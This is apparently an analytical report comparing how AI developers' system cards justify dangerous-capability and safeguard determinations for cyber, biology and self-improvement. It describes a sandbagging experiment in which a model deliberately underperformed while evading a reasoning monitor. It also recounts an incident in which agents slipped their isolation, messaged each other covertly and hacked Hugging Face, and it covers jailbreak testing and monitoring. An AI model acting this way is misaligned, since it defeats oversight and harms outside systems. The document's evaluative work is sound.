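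Version 3 of the policy still has no cyber threshold, and the Opus 4.8 card reports its cyber tests in chapter 3, separately from the evaluations under the policy in chapter 2. Anthropic nevertheless limits access to its Mythos models to vetted organisations, partly because of their cyber abilities, and it gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. But because no threshold in the policy triggers these measures, Anthropic can relax them without changing the policy. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, since the drop could come from blocking fewer harmless requests, but the policy has no cyber threshold that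 an outsider could check the claim against. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview, also cite a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a reader would need to check that document too before concluding that no rule applies.

OpenAI has "research categories" for dangers that it thinks need work but does not yet track formally. One is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to sandbag. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch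 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

That finding isn't tied to a threshold, but it matters for every row of the table where a low score supports the conclusion. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra did so in the real tests.

Third-party summaries can blur the difference between a threshold and monitoring, so readers can confirm whether a category has a threshold only by checking the framework itself. In November the Future of Life Institute described GPT-5's cyber and self-improvement categories as "tracked as part of ongoing safety monitoring", wording similar to its entry for Anthropic's cyber tests. But OpenAI's framework had High and Critical thresholds for both categories at the time.

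### How version 3 changed Anthropic's categories

Anthropic replaced its categories in February 2026, so the threshold assessments in its 2025 and 2026 cards are only partly comparable.

| Under version 2 | Under version 3 | Comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with little expertise to make weapons | CB-1 | Good for biology |
| Speeding up advanced or state-level weapons work | CB-2 | Loose |
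| AI research: a checkpoint and two thresholds | One threshold, based on the pace of AI progress | Weak |
| No misalignment category | High-stakes misalignment | None; the series starts in 2026 |
| Cyber, monitored only | Cyber, outside the policy | Test scores only |

The CB-2 threshold changed again in May 2026. Under version 3.1, a model reached it by being able to "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 requires more of the model, which must be able to "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. But it lowers the minimum potential harm to a level comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments for why models fell short would also work under the new wording.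 Readers can check this by applying the new definition to the arguments in the older cards.

The misalignment category has a different kind of conclusion. Anthropic first asks whether the threat model applies, meaning that people rely heavily on the AI model, and that it has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for acting autonomously and deceptively. In May, Anthropic said that this was already true of Opus 4.8 and some earlier models. The cards now report a risk level in words, such as "very low" or "low". Readers can follow the level from card to card, but they have no definition of the difference between "very low" and "low" to check it against.

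Version 3 also makes a missing assessment harder to interpret. Its requirement to publish a risk analysis with a new model probably did not apply to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic judged that model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that once its safeguards are strong enough for a threshold, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed that threshold. A future card for a weaker model could therefore omit a category without breaching the framework.

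### One long card or several documents

OpenAI and Anthropic put most of their public evidence in a single card, while Google DeepMind divided its account of Gemini 3 Pro among three documents. The short model card concludes that the model reached no Critical Capability Level. The framework report defines those levels and gives the basis for the conclusion. A methodology supplement explains where the scores came from, including cases where Google took a rival model's score from its developer's reporting instead of testing the model itself.

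Samadi argues that a set of documents is not inherently weaker than one long report, and may be clearer if readers have a stable way to navigate it. The short model card becomes a problem when it circulates without the other documents. Someone who reads only the Gemini 3 Pro card learns that the model is below every threshold, but not what the thresholds are.

A developer can also publish its documents at different times. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published a 17-page model card for what it called a preview and promised a detailed technical report once the whole model series was generally available. It described its methods for the deceptive-alignment tests in a separate research paper. To find out whether Google tested the model before release, an outsider has to check the dates of several documents, because a report published months later is weaker evidence of what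 Google knew on release day.

A single long card keeps everything in one place but can make the parts relevant to the framework hard to find. The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, of which 36 were on dangerous capabilities. The Opus 4.8 card has at least 246 pages, and the chapters on the policy evaluations and cyber take up 42 of them. The length doubled, but the share relevant to a threshold check fell from about 30% to 17%. The Opus 5.5 card is incomplete by design on misalignment. Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report for that conclusion, and its argument there takes up more than 60 pages.

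A card can also change after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card on three dates, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other products. The card lists these changes at the top, but anyone citing a figure from it should still note the date they read it.

### Measuring how much developers report

The Future of Life Institute's two comparisons cover four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. In July 2025, the institute looked at how detailed the reporting was, whether it included quantitative results and human or AI scores for comparison, and whether the developer had classified the model under its safety framework. In November, it also recorded each test's scope, details of the method, and whether the developer had tested the version it released.

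| Company | Areas covered, July 2025 | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Pages in the document | Areas covered, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 36 | 122 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 16 | 31.5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 8 | 17 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 14.5 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | No card | No card | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Not in the comparison | | | 0 |

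xAI made the only large change in four months, from no card for Grok 3 to tests in three areas for Grok 4. Meta's two areas are generous, because its card for Llama 4 contained a general description of its tests and no results. In November, the institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final round of safety tests on the version they released. There is no such entry for Google DeepMind.

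These comparisons are useful for finding missing areas but much less useful for judging the areas a card covers. In July, the institute rated Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, but the same card failed several criteria in STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used. STREAM applies to only one area, but in much more detail. Its criteria cover how the test relates to a realistic threat, how its makers built and scored it, how the developer brought out the model's ability, how the model performed, how humans or other models performed, and how the developer got from the results to its conclusion.

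Several entries in the Astra card give much of the detail needed to answer such questions. OpenAI now uses the harder format of SecureBio's virology test, which it did not use for o3. It reports the number of questions (322), the number of virologists who set the human baseline (36), an indicative threshold (31%) and Astra's score (55.78%).

It also publishes two scores for each of the four tests for the High threshold, one of which counts refusals as successes. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not know that the result depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

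The card is weaker on how OpenAI elicited the model's capabilities. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", which is too vague to let readers judge the effort or repeat it. The card also reports thresholds less completely for self-improvement than for biology. Astra scored 78.05% on finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but the accompanying text does not give the threshold.

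### What changed in the 2026 cards

Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have moved away from stating thresholds as numbers. Its 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 gave scores that would rule a threshold in or out, with a zone of uncertainty between them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 blog review of Anthropic's newest card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

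Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2. The missing number is also understandable, because no test score corresponds neatly to replacing a world-class specialist. But if the company doesn't set a threshold in advance, outsiders can no longer tell whether the company has moved it.

Easy tests have also stopped being informative. OpenAI retired both automated tests it had used for the High cyber threshold because models had saturated them. Astra got a perfect score on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. OpenAI also changed the scoring on ExploitBench and the grading on another cyber benchmark, so a reader measuring improvement should use the scores the new card reports for the older model, not those in the older model's own card.

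Meta made the largest change. For Llama 4 in 2025, it published about one page on dangerous capabilities, with no results and no classification under its framework. Samadi describes Meta's Muse Spark report as the most expansive of the eight documents he compared, with scorecards, confidence intervals and separate assessments of risk before and after safeguards. The separate assessments let readers check the conclusion about capabilities apart from the claim that the safeguards are good enough.

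## Capability determinations and the reasons given for them

For each category that a card covers, the developer can say that the model has reached the capability threshold, that it has not (a rule-out), that the developer cannot rule out that it has, or that the developer will treat the model as having reached it (a precautionary determination). Each of these four determinations commits the developer to something different and calls for a different check.

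| Determination | Example from OpenAI | What it commits the developer to | How outsiders can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Astra in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Safeguards for that level before release and, for Critical, during development | Compare the published evidence with the definition |
| Not reached | o3 in all three categories, April 2025 | Nothing further | Later events, outside tests, the developer's other statements |
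| Cannot rule out | Astra in cybersecurity, August 2026 | Starting work on safeguards | Look for changes in conduct and a firm conclusion later |
| Treated as reached | GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, February 2026 | The same safeguards as "reached" | Check the safeguards; the capability itself is hard to dispute |

Outsiders have less reason to doubt a developer that says its model has reached a threshold, because the developer accepts costs and delays by saying so. However, a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can also attract customers.

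A rule-out deserves more suspicion because it frees the company from doing anything more. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold in every category, so the framework required no safeguards before release. But a rule-out is also the easiest determination to disprove, because it implies that the model can't do certain things, and the developer was wrong if the model then does one of them.

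"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and OpenAI's framework doesn't list it among the conclusions that the advisory group can reach. The closest provisions require OpenAI to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination, and to add protections during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. A "cannot rule out" statement should therefore be temporary.

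Developers sometimes fail to distinguish between a model that has reached a threshold and one they are treating as if it had. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that it was taking a precautionary approach and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. On the same day, chief executive Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought that OpenAI had proof that the model reached the threshold.

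When, as a precaution, OpenAI treats a model as High, it is also claiming that the model is not Critical. That claim matters because a Critical finding would trigger OpenAI's promise to halt development.

### Astra's biology results

OpenAI first writes in the system card that it determined that Astra's biological abilities reach High. A few paragraphs later, it writes that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution and that further laboratory studies may change this. The second statement fits the evidence better, because the four tests for High gave mixed results.

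| Test | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that people rarely write down (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
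| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts Astra as passing three of the four tests. With or without the scoring adjustment, Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench and fails ProtocolQA. It passes the tacit-knowledge test only with the adjustment, so without it Astra would have passed two tests and failed two.

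The adjustment seems reasonable on this test. Scores of 63.33% and 90% correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 questions. It would have needed to get ten of those right to reach 80%. It got 38 of the other 44 right, about 86%, and would have passed if it had done as well on the rest. The refused questions could be harder, though, and this can't be determined from the published scores.

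For the Critical tests, OpenAI used the variant that almost never refuses, as its framework says it will. For the High tests, it published scores from a model that does refuse, adjusted to count every refusal as a success. An outsider could fairly call this a departure from the framework's wording, but it can't have made Astra look safer, because the adjustment gives the highest score the model could have got.

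The thresholds are rough. OpenAI set three of them at the 80th percentile of expert performance, but it recruited only 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench, so that threshold depends on the scores of two or three people. OpenAI is also considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test because it thinks models may have saturated them, which is surprising given that Astra scored 48.44% on one of them. If OpenAI retires both, the remaining results will be one pass and one miss.

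None of this could have made much difference to what OpenAI did. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows that the company was already treating the previous generation as High in biology and had put safeguards in place. Ruling out Critical mattered much more.

OpenAI kept one of its three tests for that level, retired the other two and added three. It published Astra's results on all six, including the retired tests.

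| Test for Critical | Status | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | Kept | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Function of a human protein | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | New | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | New | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |
| Protein binding | Retired | 30% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Retired | 90% | 11.27% |

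Astra scored far below the threshold on both tests that OpenAI retired, so it was not about to pass them. OpenAI gives a specific reason for retiring each one. In the protein-binding test, some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many right answers to look for from the name of a hidden setting, which included the phrase "single_true". In the DNA test, another AI model's predictions were treated as the correct answers, so a high score might only have meant that the tested model had copied the other model's mistakes.

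The new thresholds are less firm. OpenAI writes that setting them was difficult and calls its approach preliminary. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a baseline calculation for the test on evolution. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds, but because it published the numbers, outsiders can see if it raises any of them in a later card.

The more serious gap is that all six tests concern biological design. Poor performance at design is good evidence that a model can't do much to help an expert create a new threat, which is one route to Critical. It is weak evidence about the other route, completing a threat's whole engineering cycle without human help, because the definition also covers known, regulated threats, which nobody would need to design. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it intends to monitor, but none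 of the ten biology tests in the card measures it.

Astra also scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the design tests, slightly lower for the virus shell (0.528 against 0.529) and slightly higher for cell entry (0.45 against 0.43). Models may have stopped improving at this kind of prediction, the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect improvement, or Astra may have performed below its ability, which OpenAI found it can do undetected when told to. The rule-out is probably right, given how far Astra fell short on most tests, but it is narrower than its wording suggests.

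### The rule-out on AI self-improvement

OpenAI gives less evidence for its conclusion that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. In the most realistic of the five tests, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments (78.05%), each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The text doesn't give the indicative threshold that Astra missed, so it could be from 33 to 41 bugs.

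The text doesn't mention an indicative threshold for the other four tests. In one of them, the model must speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI gives the best human score, 72.38%, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also points out that the task is too small to show that a model could run the training of a frontier system. That caution is fair, but unlike the biology chapter, this one doesn't show how far Astra fell short.

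The tests also don't measure what the threshold describes, which is whether the model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. To assess that, OpenAI would need data on how much more its researchers get done. It released some in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, three days after publishing the card.

OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

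This doesn't contradict the rule-out. An intern who needs direction is less capable than a strong mid-career engineer, and an agent running for a day may produce much less than a person does in a day's work. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, so it can't attribute the whole increase to agents.

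Other evidence points towards High. At a presentation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said the model had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, she said a team of senior researchers might previously have done that work. Astra is Sol's more capable successor. In addition, the threshold's baseline is 2024, when researchers had far less help from AI, so even assistance that OpenAI staff now take for granted should count.

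The two statements are therefore compatible only if Astra's total effect is smaller than the effect of giving everyone a good human assistant, and the card includes no estimate of this. OpenAI had the most relevant data but used it for a different announcement. A sentence in the card explaining why OpenAI researchers' daily use of agents did not amount to High would have been more useful than another benchmark.

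OpenAI had little practical reason to avoid the High label, because in this category High requires only security controls that Astra already needed after OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology. The label could still have drawn attention from regulators and the public. Days after the card was published, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. His forecast is about future models, so Astra can be below High even if he is right.

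The Critical threshold for self-improvement is even harder to assess. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the framework defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", terms the threshold depends on. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 card without an outside evaluator. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR finds that a model has a time horizon of two months, meaning it succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two months.

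That would be a clearer rule, but METR can't yet measure such long horizons reliably. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. After discarding those attempts, METR estimated a horizon of 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). The proposed limit is well inside that range, so METR could not have said whether Sol had crossed it. METR still concluded that Sol was below Critical for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This is useful outside support for ruling out Critical, but METR's conclusion did not cover High.

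### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has relied more openly on judgement. Under version 2 of its policy, one of the thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could do this, and none thought it could.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that it based its determination primarily on a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools, and again nobody said yes. This question was stricter than the one about Opus 4.5 because it allowed for improvements that nobody had made yet, so the unanimous result is somewhat stronger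 evidence.

One strength of the survey is that Anthropic asked about the threshold itself. The respondents used the model in their own work and knew what an entry-level researcher does. But they were also employees with a stake in the release, and they probably shared many opinions before the survey. The sample was also small. If one in ten of the company's researchers believed the model could do the job, 16 chosen at random would still all say no about 19% of the time. Outsiders can't repeat the survey, so its result is an attested claim.

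Anthropic's old policy required an affirmative case for each model, so the company had to treat any model it could not clear as having crossed the capability threshold. When Anthropic admitted with Opus 4.6 that it was getting harder to confidently rule this out, the admission was therefore more significant than it would have been from OpenAI.

Version 3 of Anthropic's framework sets a threshold based on the overall pace of AI progress, so a survey about replacing junior staff is no longer enough to determine whether a model has crossed it. A company might speed up a lot without replacing anyone, or replace junior staff while a shortage of computing power limits the overall pace. The uncertain rule-out in Anthropic's newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, would also have been hard to reconcile with the affirmative case that version 2 required.

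### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in cybersecurity

Astra's cybersecurity determination is the clearest public example of a company moving from uncertainty to a firm conclusion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a view it had reached only the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It published no scores, so at that point outsiders could judge only its actions.

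OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to figures OpenAI published a month later, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the announcement. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The determination changed how OpenAI handled Astra, but it barely reduced the total computing power used for reinforcement learning.

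On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI made a firm determination that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the flaws in a public benchmark during training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these and also found two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. It broke into the public release after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in well-protected real systems, and this test used real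 systems with unknown flaws.

The evidence still doesn't fully fit the definition of Critical. One route requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, and the other requires a novel attack strategy carried out end to end against a hardened target. The card's description of Astra matches the first route, but the card gives results from OpenAI's own experts for only one browser and one operating system, and the outside tester Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have used Irregular's finding to argue for High. OpenAI chose the stricter level, somewhat against its own interest, which makes the determination more believable.

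### The Hugging Face incident as a test of a rule-out

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had to interpret the same definition for a weaker set of models. On 9 July it released GPT-5.6 Sol and treated it as High in cybersecurity, which implied it was below Critical. Two days later, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how this happened. OpenAI was running a difficult test of agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work offline and alone, but they used an internal software store to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for solutions to the test on other companies' systems. They attacked Hugging Face over several days and later gained full control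 of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several critics who argued that the models had reached Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, but said it could be disputed because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough to count.

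OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with external advisers and would publish a technical report. In its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI had promised to take its findings to the advisory group and the board's safety committee under the framework.

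Comparing the definition with the events piece by piece shows where the disagreement lies.

| Part of the definition | What happened in July | Did the models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | The agents used several | Yes |
| No human intervention | No human directed the attack | Yes |
| All severity levels | Full control of one server and high-level access to several clusters | Disputed |
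| Many hardened critical systems | OpenAI's software store, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and Hugging Face | Doubtful |
| Alternatively, a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal | The agents planned and carried out the whole attack while trying to solve a test | Yes, if Hugging Face counts as hardened |

The last row is the critics' best argument, and it depends on the word "hardened", which OpenAI's framework doesn't define. A model is High if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while Critical refers to "hardened" ones. If Hugging Face was only reasonably hardened, the attack fits the description of High. Some facts support this reading. The agents started with user credentials left exposed on the internet, and a company's data-processing servers are probably easier to attack than the browser that Astra broke into.

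Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led Epoch to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If so, the incident revealed more about what the models were willing to do than about what they could do. But this doesn't settle whether the capability was High or Critical, since a predictable capability can still be above the threshold.

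OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the best available scaffolds, and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents when it tested the model against the browser. If teams of agents count towards Astra's capability, it is hard to defend OpenAI's determination by saying that many agents carried out the attack together and no single model could have. The team in the attack was far larger, however. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says that pooling their work took them well beyond what an individual agent might have achieved.

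The critics' argument overstates the evidence against Sol's own rule-out. That evidence is weak because Sol played a small part in the attack and followed a path that other agents had found. According to OpenAI, a different model, which it calls Internal Model 1, drove the main attack. Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data. In August, after the incident, OpenAI released an updated Sol and again treated it as High.

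The case for Critical is much stronger for Internal Model 1, but OpenAI published no finding that the model fell below that level. It never planned to release the model, so there was no system card. OpenAI later said that Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies that it had not put Internal Model 1 at that level. Its framework covers agents used only inside the company if they represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to Sol but also, in its first statement, as "even more capable", so an outsider can't tell whether the framework required a determination.

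The timing also raises doubts about what information reaches the people who make determinations. Agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store on 26 June, and an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI promises to base determinations on all the available evidence, but that doesn't help if the evidence is unrecognised in the logs of a training run. The signs concerned Internal Model 1, so they would not necessarily have changed the conclusion about Sol, but they were direct evidence, two weeks before the Sol card, of what a model of similar size could do.

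OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. Internal Model 1 attacked Hugging Face while it was still being tested in the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would have come too late to prevent the attack. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

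## Safeguard determinations and safeguards reports

When a developer finds that a model has reached a threshold, or decides to treat it as if it had, the developer must also decide whether its safeguards are good enough for that model. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Until February 2026, Anthropic required them to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Outsiders can't directly check whether safeguards meet criteria like these, but they can examine the argument behind the determination and what the developer published to support each premise.

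### The four premises

The developer must have a threat model that identifies the main ways the model could lead to severe harm, and protections aimed at each of them. Tests must show that these protections work as deployed to the public, against attackers as skilled and patient as the real ones. The remaining risk must be low enough to accept.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A reader who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9 to the fourth power). Cards contain far more about tests than about the other premises because tests produce numbers. But a 99% refusal rate means little if the real danger comes by a route nobody tested, or if the company would have accepted 70%.

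### Astra's two risk pathways

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The summary leaves out details that attackers could use, and OpenAI says the full report informed the decision that the protections were sufficient for a public launch.

OpenAI considers two pathways to severe cyber harm. The first is misuse, in which someone uses Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. It also considers attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across many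 sessions and accounts, or who take over a trusted user's account.

In the second pathway, Astra itself might gain unauthorized access, get around security controls or attack someone else's live system, even without a malicious user. This can happen inside OpenAI before any release, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

The protections against misuse come in layers:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests.
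- Activation classifiers, which watch the model's internal activity, pause an answer that looks likely to become harmful while a second check runs.
- A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a separate reasoning model decides whether to block the response.
- OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of risky requests, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users.

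OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training to prevent unauthorised action, teaching Astra to stay within what its users and developers have authorised. As a second safeguard, a monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before and between actions) and can pause or end a task.

| Premise | Misuse | Unauthorised action by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Three cyber scenarios public; biology scenarios secret | Kinds of harmful action listed |
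| Protections | Refusals, classifiers, account enforcement, vetted access | Alignment training, monitoring, isolation inside OpenAI |
| Tests | 91.5% refusal on cyber jailbreaks; several rounds of attacks on the whole system | No break-in attempts in a simulated test, against 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Remaining risk | Judged sufficiently low; no estimate | Judged sufficiently low; no estimate |

### What the misuse tests show

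The most prominent figure is Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which was 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had instructed AI attackers to write these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score partly results from how the test was designed. OpenAI says it expected older models to do badly.

Astra's own score is also limited as evidence because the prompts were tuned to its predecessors. Real attackers will tune their prompts to Astra, which makes this an easier test. To address this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, and ran a second test with attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra beat earlier models on the second test too.

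In the second test, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts. This is the right measure for a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would get through at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a prompt that works once may yield little of use, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the chance of a breach rises with repeated attempts, even when the refusal rate is good.

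The 91.5% figure also describes the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product, so it is good evidence that one layer improved but weak evidence of how hard it is to get a working exploit from the product.

Tests of the model together with its safeguards bear more directly on that. OpenAI replayed old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none let Astra succeed on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploits for known flaws. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI says it added mitigations for these. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which indicates how much effort went into it but not how hard the system is to break.

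Four private firms then attacked the system with more information than an ordinary user gets, including which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. The card doesn't give the threshold for either, so readers can't tell whether the firms found no notable jailbreaks or several that fell just short of the criteria.

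Results also depend heavily on who writes the questions. In OpenAI's own biology tests of the model, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe requests and 97.0% of the dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. When SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own question set, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Some of the answers it gave to the rest may have been harmless, since SecureBio noted when it assessed Sol that non-refusals vary a lot in risk.

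OpenAI gives no separate result for two threats it names: a project split across sessions and accounts, where each request may be permissible on its own, and the hijacked account of a trusted user. Astra completes only 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under its normal safeguards, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. The programme is meant to allow this, and even with that access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. But for these users the protection depends largely on vetting, monitoring and account security, and OpenAI published no test of how often vetting fails.

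### What the tests of unauthorised action show

OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. The simulation contained "honeypots", targets in the surrounding infrastructure that a model might attack instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI reported these results two days before it released the card. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

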